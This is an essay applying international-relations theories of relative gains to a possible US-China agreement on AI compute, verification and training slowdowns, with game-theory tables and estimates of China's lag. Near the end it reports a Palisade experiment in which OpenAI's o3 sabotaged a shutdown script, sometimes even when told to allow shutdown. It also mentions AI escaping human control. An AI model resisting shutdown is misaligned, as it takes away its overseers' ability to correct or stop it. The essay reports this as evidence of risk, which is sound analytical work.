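# Relative gains and international cooperation on AI compute and verification

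## What an AI agreement would ask of the leader

Proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) aim to slow, limit or inspect the development of the most capable systems, which could escape human control or help people mount cyberattacks and build biological weapons. Such an agreement burdens its members unevenly, because the state with the most capable AI (the leader) could lose its advantage over its closest rival (the follower). Scholars of international relations call this a problem of relative gains, in which a state may turn down a deal that would benefit it because the deal would benefit a rival more.

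In late 2026 the leader is the United States and the follower is China. Suppose the two governments have drafted a treaty and the American president has to decide whether to sign it. Each country would train new models more slowly, inspectors would verify this, and both countries would face a smaller risk of catastrophe. China would also use the slower years to catch up, reducing the American lead from some months to very little.

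A proposal of September 2026 comes close to this case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then has companies in democracies coordinate, and finally attempts coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei warned that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari 2026) reports that President Trump rejected any slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". Even people who want a larger lead are unsure how large it would have to be to make restraint comfortable. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer.

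No authority above states can force them to keep a promise, a condition international relations scholars call anarchy. A leader that signs an AI agreement must therefore rely on its own ability to notice cheating and respond to it.

### Why agreements focus on compute

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly. This repeats over trillions of fragments. Each fragment requires about six arithmetic operations per parameter, so the total is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters in use and *D* the number of fragments. With 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments, the total is 6 ×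 10²⁴ operations. More parameters and more text generally make a better model, but both require more operations. Later phases, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, now take a large part of the total. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that these phases grew from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026.

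Compute suits an agreement because it is physical. The most advanced chips come from a few factories, which depend on lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes and is not allowed to sell to China. The chips sit in data centres that draw as much power as a city. Electricity alone does not replace the chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian finds that advanced chips and memory still set the limit on the country's AI industry.

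A government can also cut off the supply of compute. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in data centres abroad. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents much of its compute overseas. According to unnamed insiders cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

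Ideas are harder to hold back. A training method can cross a border in a published paper or with an engineer who changes jobs. A follower can also use distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that the performance of its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress that distillation can improve a model only up to a point, and that Chinese laboratories have made real advances of their own in getting more from fewer chips.

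Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. A treaty could therefore limit how much compute each side owns far more easily than how each side uses it.

### Three measures of a lead

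People who say that one country is "ahead" in AI may mean any of three things. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the leader's and the follower's best models at one moment. The calendar lag is the time since the leader's best models were as capable as the follower's are now. It differs from catch-up time, which is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped. A country's share of world compute measures the computing resources it has for building AI, regardless of how capable its current models are.

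Two models from 2025 show how far these measures can diverge. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many tests into a single scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November. That capability gap is small, since the margin of error on the Kimi score alone is about two points either way. The calendar lag was nearly seven months, because OpenAI's o3 had already passed 145 in April. The gap in training compute was far larger, at about sixteen to one: Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi. One model's training compute is only a proxy for a country's share of compute, but planned spending also favors the American companies. Chan compared the $650 billion that four of them planned to spend in 2026 with Alibaba's plan to spend $53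 billion over three years.

How much the United States would give up therefore depends on which measure the treaty uses. Capping both countries at the same amount of compute would eliminate its largest lead, while freezing current models would mean giving up a few points on a test.

### How many months ahead?

Most published estimates of the American lead fall between four and nine months. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a six-month gap. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Claude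 Opus 4.6 from February, a four-month gap. In June, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing company Artificial Analysis expected it to cut the gap on its index between the best open models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones from 12 points to 3, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). Weeks later the same model scored 47, 18 points behind the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2. The larger gap reflected a stronger model from Anthropic and a rebuilt index, rather than a decline in Chinese ability. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* described how Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index so that laboratories could not train on most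 of the test.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3 trails Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months, and suggested that chip rules and defences against distillation could widen the lag to nine. GLM 5.3 is not China's strongest model, however. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of China's lag in early December 2026, though four months remains plausible in some fields.

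Part of the uncertainty comes from the tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Easy tests obscure differences between models that score near the top, and developers can prepare for public tests. This helps explain why Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% (Caixin Global, 2026) in the same month that CAISI measured a lag of eight months. In October, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on LiveBench, another public benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

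Converting scores into months adds further error. Companies release models at irregular intervals, so the estimated lag depends on whether an analyst matches a Chinese model to the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend line. The blogger scaling01 prefers the trend line in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index since late 2024, so the five-point gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking is about four months by the trend line and nearly seven by matching models. These comparisons also leave out models that either side has built but not released.

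### What the leader would sign away

The mildest demand is verification, which means checking by inspection, records, sensors or intelligence that a party keeps its commitments. Amodei's embedded evaluators, with access like that of employees, are a domestic version, and Anthropic committed to admitting them. An international version would admit people who answer partly to a rival. The leader would have to reveal details of its data centres and perhaps its methods, which are worth more to the follower than the follower's are to the leader. The follower would have to reveal how much compute it really has and where it came from. This could be awkward for China, as Chan lists smuggled chips and rented overseas capacity among the likely reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed close.

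The United States already restricts chip exports, and China could ask it to loosen those controls in return for Chinese limits on AI training. Washington would give up its main means of slowing the follower, and would find it hard to take back chips already sold. Beijing would give up some freedom in training, and would again depend on a supplier that could cut it off. Chan judges that the controls slow China in the near term but speed up the growth of its own chip industry in the longer term. If so, the American concession loses value every year, which is a reason for Washington to trade it early.

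Under pooled oversight, the most far-reaching option, a joint body would hold authority over AI development that its members would otherwise control alone, such as the power to approve or refuse any training run above a certain size. The leader would lose the sole right to decide when to build its next model, and a rival's vote could delay its best project. The follower would give up the same right over a weaker programme, along with any hope of overtaking the leader by surprise, but would gain a say over the strongest programme in the world.

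### Two games

Game theory is a compact way to analyze whether such promises would hold. In both tables below, each side chooses either to restrain its AI development or to advance it. The numbers rank each side's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the leader's number first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by advancing whatever the other does:

| | Follower restrains | Follower advances |
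|---|---|---|
| **Leader restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Leader advances** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the follower holds back, the leader gets 4 by advancing and 3 by holding back. If the follower advances, the leader gets 2 by advancing and 1 by holding back. The leader therefore does better by advancing in either case. The follower reasons in the same way, so both advance and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, puts a defence minister in this position. A verifiable limit on autonomous weapons would keep rough parity with the rival, but the minister would do best by building them while the rival holds back.

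The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. It differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that mutual restraint is the best outcome for both.

| | Follower restrains | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Leader advances** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side now wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual advance are both stable. The leader's choice depends on *p*, its estimate of the chance that the follower will show restraint. If the payoffs are treated as amounts and not just rankings, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and advancing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better when *p* exceeds one half. In the stag hunt simulations in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairs of learning programs settled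 on the stag, and some settled on the hare, which is safer but yields less.

Verification must be backed by a penalty in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, inspectors only need to raise *p*, the probability the leader assigns to the follower's restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, the leader would advance even if it were certain that the follower would restrain itself, so detection has to bring a penalty. If advancing against a partner who restrains carries a penalty of more than one point, its payoff falls from 4 to below the 3 for mutual restraint, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

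Researchers disagree about which payoff table describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Other theorists hold that the race itself is a stag hunt, since war or a loss of control would ruin the winner too. A bleaker possibility is deadlock, in which both sides prefer racing together to restraining together, so a treaty would benefit neither. Each round of the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has this structure, with a payoff of 2 for mutual unsafe development and 1 for mutual safe development. Over the whole race, safety becomes the better joint outcome only when the maximum risk that a player builds up through unsafe development exceeds about 13%.

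Both tables also treat the leader and the follower as equals, which they are not. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one of them ahead, that each choose to race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on expert surveys, and vary the size of the lead, the value of winning, the harm from a catastrophe and the uncertainty about the technology. Both states race if they are nearly level and catastrophe seems a small loss compared with defeat, and both pause if catastrophe seems bad enough. The cases in between are a stag hunt and an asymmetric case that neither table contains, in which the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. Lowering the value of winning leaves more room for a mutual pause. The New Indian Express observed that Trump's remark about winning sets that value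 at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement.

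## Relative gains: the definition and the arithmetic

Both payoff tables above assume that each side cares only about its own payoff. A leader that also cares how well the follower does would evaluate the same outcomes differently. International relations scholars disagreed through the 1980s and 1990s about whether states reason this way.

### The dispute

Kenneth Waltz, the central figure of neorealism, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that an insecure state considering a profitable deal asks "Who will gain more?" If the gains split two to one, the state that gains more can use the surplus to damage or destroy the other. Friendly relations do not remove this worry, because neither government knows what the other will want later. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) developed this point into a general explanation of why cooperation fails. He called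 states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they all fear being outranked, even though not all of them want to outrank others.

Robert Keohane, Robert Axelrod and other liberal institutionalists agreed that no authority stands above states, but still expected a good deal of cooperation. In their account, a state wants to gain as much as it can and doesn't care what its partner gains. The main obstacle to cooperation is cheating, which repeated interaction does the most to remedy. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two rivals that may leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows the other would retaliate in kind.

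The prisoner's dilemma in the previous section shows how much patience this takes. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one, and suppose that a single violation ends cooperation for good. A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − *d*). A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, for a discounted total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). A state does at least as well by keeping the agreement as by cheating if *d* is at least one half.

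The institutionalists allowed exceptions. Keohane thought that relative gains could obstruct cooperation where states compete for something like status, and Charles Lipson expected them to matter in security relationships. An AI treaty between Washington and Beijing falls under Lipson's exception, so both schools would expect relative gains to matter there. Grieco remarked that his opponents could best prove their theory in military dealings between East and West, where it was least likely to succeed. By that standard, a working AI treaty would be strong evidence for the institutionalists, though we would learn little from a failed one.

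Some of the evidence comes from friendly countries. According to studies Grieco cites, a plan for European monetary union broke down between 1972 and 1976 because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought they were carrying too much of the burden and that West Germany was gaining too much. The system that replaced it came with special subsidies for Italy and Ireland. Norway became more favorable to a Nordic economic union in the late 1960s partly because Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would support Norwegian industry. Governments in these cases counted each other's gains, and a payment was often enough to bring the reluctant ones in.

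### Grieco's formula

Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. The state signs if *U* is above zero. Setting *k* to zero gives the state that Keohane and Axelrod had in mind. Grieco held that *k* is positive even between allies, and likened it to a term in Lewis Richardson's model of arms races that measures how strongly one state feels it must match another's weapons.

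Suppose an AI pact lowers the risk of a catastrophe, and each side values that reduction at 4. The leader gives up business worth 2, and the follower receives technical help worth 1. The leader's net gain is then 2 and the follower's is 5, so the pact is worth 2 − 3*k* to the leader, which signs only if *k* is below 2/3. If the follower bears more of the cost of inspection, so that one unit moves from the follower to the leader, the gains become 3 and 4. The pact is then worth 3 − *k* to the leader, which signs if *k* is below 3. Moving one of the seven units of total gain makes the limit on *k* 4.5 times as high, because the transfer both adds to the leader's gain and shrinks the gap.

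Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that Grieco's formula allows deals that his prose rules out. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse or leave an arrangement if its partners gain more. But under the formula, if a state with a *k* of 0.7 gains 25 while its partner gains 60, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts it. Lieshout counted this against the formula. It seems a better reason to doubt the prose, since very few treaties would exist if states rejected every unequal deal.

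Lieshout's complaint about the starting point has more bearing on AI. Grieco compared the two sides' gains without asking what would happen if they signed nothing. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance, because refusing would be worse. In the AI example, if avoiding a catastrophe is worth 10 to each side instead of 4, the gains become 8 and 11. The gap is still 3, but the leader now signs at any *k* below 8/3. An American president who thinks racing is very dangerous can therefore accept a treaty that a less worried president would reject, even if both are equally suspicious of China.

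A gap in the state's own favour adds to *U*, which fits poorly with the word "defensive", because a purely defensive state would ignore the second term whenever it was ahead. A measure that lowers the leader's payoff by 1 and the follower's by 5 is worth −1 + 4*k* to the leader, so any leader with a *k* above 1/4 would adopt it. Chip export controls fit this description if they lose American companies some sales but harm Chinese laboratories much more.

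An even split of the gains, 3.5 each, closes the gap, and the leader then signs whatever the value of its *k*. If states could always adjust the terms this way, relative gains would never block a deal. Fearon argues that two conditions must hold together for them to do so. The states must be unable to promise that neither will later use its larger gain to extract concessions from the other, and they must be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves their present balance of power. He complains that supporters of the relative-gains argument never explained when the second condition holds. Grieco's reply, which Fearon quotes, was that states "can and sometimes do receive unequal gains" and that bargaining will not always even them out.

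Grieco is right about that, and Fearon's model helps to explain it. The longer the parties expect a treaty to last, the more its terms are worth, and the harder each side bargains over them. Repeated dealings make a treaty easier to enforce once it is signed but can delay the signing for years. For an AI treaty, the division of gains depends partly on money and technical help and partly on how the treaty sets its limits, since a freeze and an equal cap favour different sides.

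### From stag hunt to prisoner's dilemma

Grieco's formula gives the value of a single deal to a state. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, asked how a whole game changes when the players care about gaps between their payoffs. A simple way to see his argument is to replace each payoff with the state's own payoff minus *r* times its rival's. At *r* = 0 the state ignores its rival, and at *r* = 1 it cares only about the difference between them. This *r* is closely related to Grieco's *k*, because dividing his formula by 1 + *k* gives *V* − *rW*, with *r* = *k*/(1 + *k*).

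In the stag hunt from the previous section, the leader's payoffs change as follows:

| Outcome | Leader's value | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 − 4*r* | 4 | 3.2 | 2 | 0 |
| Leader advances alone | 3 − *r* | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both advance | 2 − 2*r* | 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader restrains alone | 1 − 3*r* | 1 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −2 |

If the follower restrains itself, the leader does better by also restraining itself when 4 − 4*r* is larger than 3 − *r*, which is when *r* is below 1/3. Above 1/3, the leader prefers to advance whatever the follower does. Both sides still prefer restraining together to racing together, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma.

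Concern about the gap makes cooperation harder well before *r* reaches 1/3. For restraint to be worthwhile for the leader, the probability that the follower also shows restraint must be at least (1 + *r*)/(2 − 2*r*). This threshold is one half at *r* = 0 and 75% at *r* = 0.2, and it approaches certainty as *r* approaches 1/3. Inspectors who could reassure a leader that ignored the gap may therefore fail to reassure one that minds it a little, even though both leaders would prefer mutual restraint.

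Snidal concluded that relative gains do hinder cooperation between two states, but matter much less if the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is consistent with this, since cooperation there can survive a moderate concern for the gap. In a prisoner's dilemma, any concern for the gap makes cooperation harder. Making the same substitution in that table raises the patience that cooperation requires from one half to (1 + 2*r*)/(2 + *r*), which is 0.8 at *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1 the requirement reaches 1, and no amount of patience is enough.

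In the last column of the table, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth nothing. The game has become zero-sum. Whatever one side wins the other loses, so they could not both do better by avoiding an arms race. By contrast, *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that can both gain by limiting their competition. They arm to deter each other and to get their way in disputes. Arming is wasteful in this model because each side's spending makes peace less valuable to it, which drives further arming.

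A state with *r* = 1 would also be indifferent to a catastrophe in which both sides lost 100, since 100 minus 100 is zero. No government that wants its country to survive has such preferences. President Trump's remark about winning comes close to the zero-sum view, but it leaves out the possibility that both countries lose.

### More rivals, weaker worries

Snidal's best-known result is that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows. Suppose that each of *n* states compares its own gain with the average gain of all the others. Two of them strike a deal that brings each a gain of *g*, and the rest gain nothing. From the point of view of either partner, the average gain among the others is *g*/(*n* − 1), so the deal is worth

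*g*(1 − *r*/(*n* − 1))

When *r* is 0.9, the deal is worth 10% of *g* with two states, 55% with three and about 78% with five. Each partner loses a little ground to the other but gains on all the other states. The states outside the deal lose ground to both partners, which gives them a reason to make deals of their own. Concern for relative position can then encourage cooperation.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated this in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case. Snidal replied with a further proof that the effect of the number of states does not depend on those assumptions. Powell, who explains concern about gaps in gains by the chance that a rival will use its gains in a later war, defended trying different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them. Grieco found Powell's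 model constructive but thought it missed other reasons for states to be sensitive to gaps.

Snidal's result holds best among several powers of similar strength that worry about each other equally. A proof can't show how a particular government weighs its rivals. If Washington compares itself with China alone, the deal is worth *g*(1 − *r*) to the United States, however many other countries exist.

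The kind of benefit also matters. According to a project description in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, Snidal's model covers only two cooperating states and gives the wrong answer for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is a public good. Suppose restraint by the two leading states gives every country a benefit of 4 but imposes a loss of 2 on each of the two, and *r* is one half. If no other states exist, each partner gains 2 on balance, subtracts half of the other's gain of 2, and values the pact at 1. If a third country enjoys the safety without restraining itself, the average gain of the other states rises to 3, which cuts the value of the pact to each partner to 0.5. With many such bystanders, the value falls towards zero. More states then make a safety pact less attractive, provided that the two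 partners regard the bystanders as rivals.

### Only two powers

The number of states at the frontier of AI is very close to two. By Snidal's reasoning this is nearly the worst case for cooperation, because the leader cannot offset what it concedes to its only serious rival with gains over third countries. Having only two states also makes bargaining harder. Fearon points out that in talks among many states, a government that holds out for better terms risks the others signing without it. France and Germany used that threat against Britain when they negotiated the Single European Act. Neither the United States nor China faces it, because an AI treaty that left out either country would achieve little.

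Axelrod and Keohane's work, by contrast, suggests that cooperation is easier with fewer partners, because it is easier to watch one than twenty, and to identify and punish whoever broke the agreement. Lieshout, although he starts from realist assumptions, also expects cooperation to be easier in a group small enough for members to notice when one of them fails to perform. In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), Charlie Andrade, a student of political science, applies a similar argument to companies. He counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the true frontier across the two countries, compared with some 50,000 exporters in the trade that American controls failed to discipline in 2019. He expects this advantage to shrink as capable open models spread and Chinese laboratories sell more services abroad.

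In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, more frequent monitoring can offset stronger rivalry. Let *r* be 0.8. In a world of five equal rivals, two partners need a *d* of about 0.64 to keep their agreement, because each counts the other's gain at only a quarter of the full weight. If they are the only two powers, they need about 0.93. When rounds are a year apart, a government that values next year at 90% of this year would keep the agreement with five rivals but break it with two. If inspectors report every month, the next round is only a month away, and the same government values it at about 99%, which is enough to keep the agreement even when there are only two powers.

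This holds only if a month of cheating leaves both sides able to carry on as before. Fearon warns that retaliation stops working when an advantage gained now weakens the other side's ability to respond later, and AI could well produce such advantages. A treaty between two powers therefore depends more on inspection than a treaty among five would, though inspection should also be easier to organise.

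### Would arms control help China?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make a relative-gains argument against any AI treaty with China. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They start from the premise that China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it would gain a net advantage if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They also claim that Beijing intends to cheat. American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. They argue that inspectors could not detect this, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign with no visible change in inventory.

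Their alternative is to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and talent, and to move as fast as possible. They estimate that the West's hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. They cite as precedents Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control.

Dodge and Hochberg's conclusion does not follow from China being behind alone. A treaty narrows the lead, compared with having no treaty, only if it slows the leader more than the follower. Epoch AI finds that China has lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, which suggests that the two frontiers have moved at roughly the same speed. If both sides then slowed by the same amount and kept their word, the gap in ability would stay about the same. Distillation, which Dodge and Hochberg believe China uses, complicates this. If the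 American frontier slowed, Chinese laboratories would at first get closer to the existing American models, but would later have less to copy.

The argument therefore depends mostly on cheating. In the earlier pact, the leader gains 2 and the follower 5. If undetected cheating would change these payoffs to −2 and 6, a leader that ignores the gap would sign if it put the chance of such cheating below 50%. A leader with a *k* of 1/4 values the honest pact at 1.25 and the broken one at −4, so it would sign only below about 24%. Dodge and Hochberg put the chance near certainty, and anyone who agrees with them should refuse this pact at any *k*. The argument then no longer depends on relative gains and becomes the cheating problem that Keohane and Axelrod thought inspection and retaliation could solve.

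The denial policy that Dodge and Hochberg recommend weakens their claim that computing time, models, talent and electricity are not open to inspections or ceilings. It requires the United States to track advanced chips across borders, into rented cloud services and among the hardware already in circulation. They concede that current enforcement has gaps, citing fraud charges in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought such chips through cloud services. If Washington can close these gaps, it will know a good deal about how much compute China has, which is most of what a cap on compute would require. If it can't, some chips will still get past the denial policy. But a treaty would also have to cover chips made in China, which American customs officers can't reach.

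The best reply to Dodge and Hochberg is that they compare China's gain with America's but never estimate what a treaty would be worth to the United States on its own account, the *V* in Grieco's formula. Some of their evidence suggests that *V* could be large. They report an experiment by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that it is "incredibly important" to find a way to control the spread of such capability. If a treaty reduced that danger, the United States might reasonably sign even though China gained more. The case for refusing requires a very high *k*, a very low *V* or near-certain cheating, and Dodge and Hochberg argue only that cheating is nearly certain.

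Their objection is weakest against agreements that benefit both sides about equally. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI systems, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Andrade, writing in China Focus, proposes building on this with a channel for notifying the other side of incidents in command systems that use AI. Both sides would gain almost equally from such a channel, so even a very suspicious leader could accept it. But the 2024 agreement was non-binding and required neither country to give up any compute, so it offers little evidence about how Washington would treat a pact that narrowed its lead.

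## When a lead can be used against a rival

Grieco's *k* measures how much a government minds a rival's larger gain but doesn't explain why. One explanation is that the rival might later use the extra gain against it. If so, *k* should be high where an advantage can become military force or a credible threat, and close to zero where it can't. How much relative gains matter for AI then depends on what a lead would let one state do to another.

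### From gains to threats

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' behaviour to the constraints they face rather than to different preferences. The states in his game want only to gain as much as possible for themselves. They first choose whether to cooperate in an exchange where each could profit by exploiting the other, and then whether to attack. Fighting uses up resources, but the state that gained more from the exchange is more likely to win. If neither attacks, the exchange continues.

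In the AI pact from the previous section, the leader gained 2 and the follower 5. Suppose, to simplify, that the two also dispute something worth 20, such as influence over a region. Each now holds half of it, and the winner of a war would take it all. Without the pact, each side has an even chance of winning, so it could expect 10 on average from a war, minus its losses from fighting. Since each already has 10, neither attacks. Now suppose the follower's extra gain of 3 from the pact raises its chance of victory to 65%. It could then expect 13 from a war, minus those losses.

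If war costs each side 2, the follower expects 11 from attacking and 10 from peace, so it attacks. The leader then expects a total of 7, with 5 from the war and 2 from the pact. It would have had 10 without the pact, so it refuses to sign, even though it does not care about the follower's gain in itself. If war costs each side 4, the follower expects only 9 from attacking, so it stays at peace. The leader then gets 12 with the pact, so it signs. Cooperation becomes possible once war costs each side at least 3.

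The follower may not need to fight. When war costs 2, the follower would accept any settlement that gives it more than 11 of the 20, and the leader would accept any that leaves it more than 5. If they split the difference, the leader keeps 7. Its 2 from the pact brings it to 9, less than the 10 it started with, so a credible threat can be enough to make the leader refuse the pact.

In Grieco's formula, the leader in this example has a *k* of 5/3 when war would do little damage and a *k* of zero when it would do a lot, although its preferences are the same in both cases. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, suggested reading the formula as a reduced form, a shorthand for the outcome of a fuller model. He thought Grieco was wrong to treat it as true of all states in all circumstances.

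Political scientist Steven Miller takes the criticism further in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*. Economists assume that monopolists and competitive firms both maximise profit, and they explain differences in behaviour by the market. Realists and liberals instead gave states different preferences and argued about which were correct. No evidence can settle that dispute, because a state that refuses an unequal deal may dislike the gap itself or may fear what its rival will do with it. Miller also notes that anarchy is constant, so it can't explain why states cooperate in some cases and not in others.

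The Open University's *China and the USA* explains that many realists expect states to worry more about relative gains when dealing with a powerful and hostile rival than with a state that seems less of a threat.

Miller goes too far in also claiming that all gains are relative because states bargain over things they must divide, such as territory. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe is a public good, which nobody has to divide. But Miller's point that a game has no next round if one side can eliminate the other reinforces Fearon's warning about retaliation.

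Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China enormously destructive. Powell's reasoning therefore implies that each should care fairly little about the other's gains. AI would change this if it allowed one of them to disarm or coerce the other without suffering unacceptable losses.

### Two historical tests

If states worry about relative gains because they fear force, allies should worry less about each other's gains than enemies do. Two studies of trade and technology found almost the opposite.

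Michael Mastanduno (1991), in *Do Relative Gains Matter?*, compared American responses to Japanese industrial policy in aircraft, satellites and high-definition television in the late 1980s. Japan was an ally that depended on American protection, so war between the two was hardly conceivable. Mastanduno found that American officials still worried about Japan's relative gains in all three industries.

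The worry changed policy most clearly in aircraft and satellites. The United States and Japan had agreed to develop a Japanese fighter, the FSX, from the American F-16. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department feared that Japan would use the technology to build a civil aircraft industry. In 1989 the administration of President George H. W. Bush reopened the deal, obtained a firmer guarantee of work for American companies and limited the transfer of sensitive software. Washington also used the threat of trade sanctions to open Japanese government satellite purchases to American suppliers. American electronics companies asked for public money to catch up with Japan in high-definition television, but the administration disliked industrial policy and turned them down.

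Peter Liberman (1996) found in *Trading with the Enemy* that two pairs of rivals kept trading even though they had good reason to expect a war. Britain and Germany remained major trading partners until the First World War began. American companies sold oil and scrap metal to Japan while it was fighting in China, and Washington did not impose serious restrictions until 1940 or cut off oil until 1941.

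These cases count against a simple version of Powell's argument, in which the danger of war alone determines how much states care about a gap. In the Japanese case, American officials feared losing industries and bargaining power, which can matter between allies. In the cases before the world wars, several great powers traded with one another, so a country that stopped selling to its enemy would have lost business to others and might have barely weakened the enemy. With so few cases, nobody can distinguish between these explanations with much confidence.

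Advanced AI chips differ from most of what Britain sold to Germany in 1913 because no third country could easily replace the American supply. The United States can therefore hold back a rival at a modest cost to itself, which would have been much harder for Britain. Even a moderate fear that China will use AI against the United States may then lead to restrictions.

### Could a lead be decisive?

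*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. Proponents of racing hold that developers can build AGI soon and that sole control of it would give a state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. They argue that a hostile state with that advantage would threaten everyone else's security and freedom. They conclude that it is better to build AGI first, since a rival is racing or probably will.

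Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, discuss the same case with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that to be decisive, such a system would have to increase military power very suddenly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual increase. It would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons.

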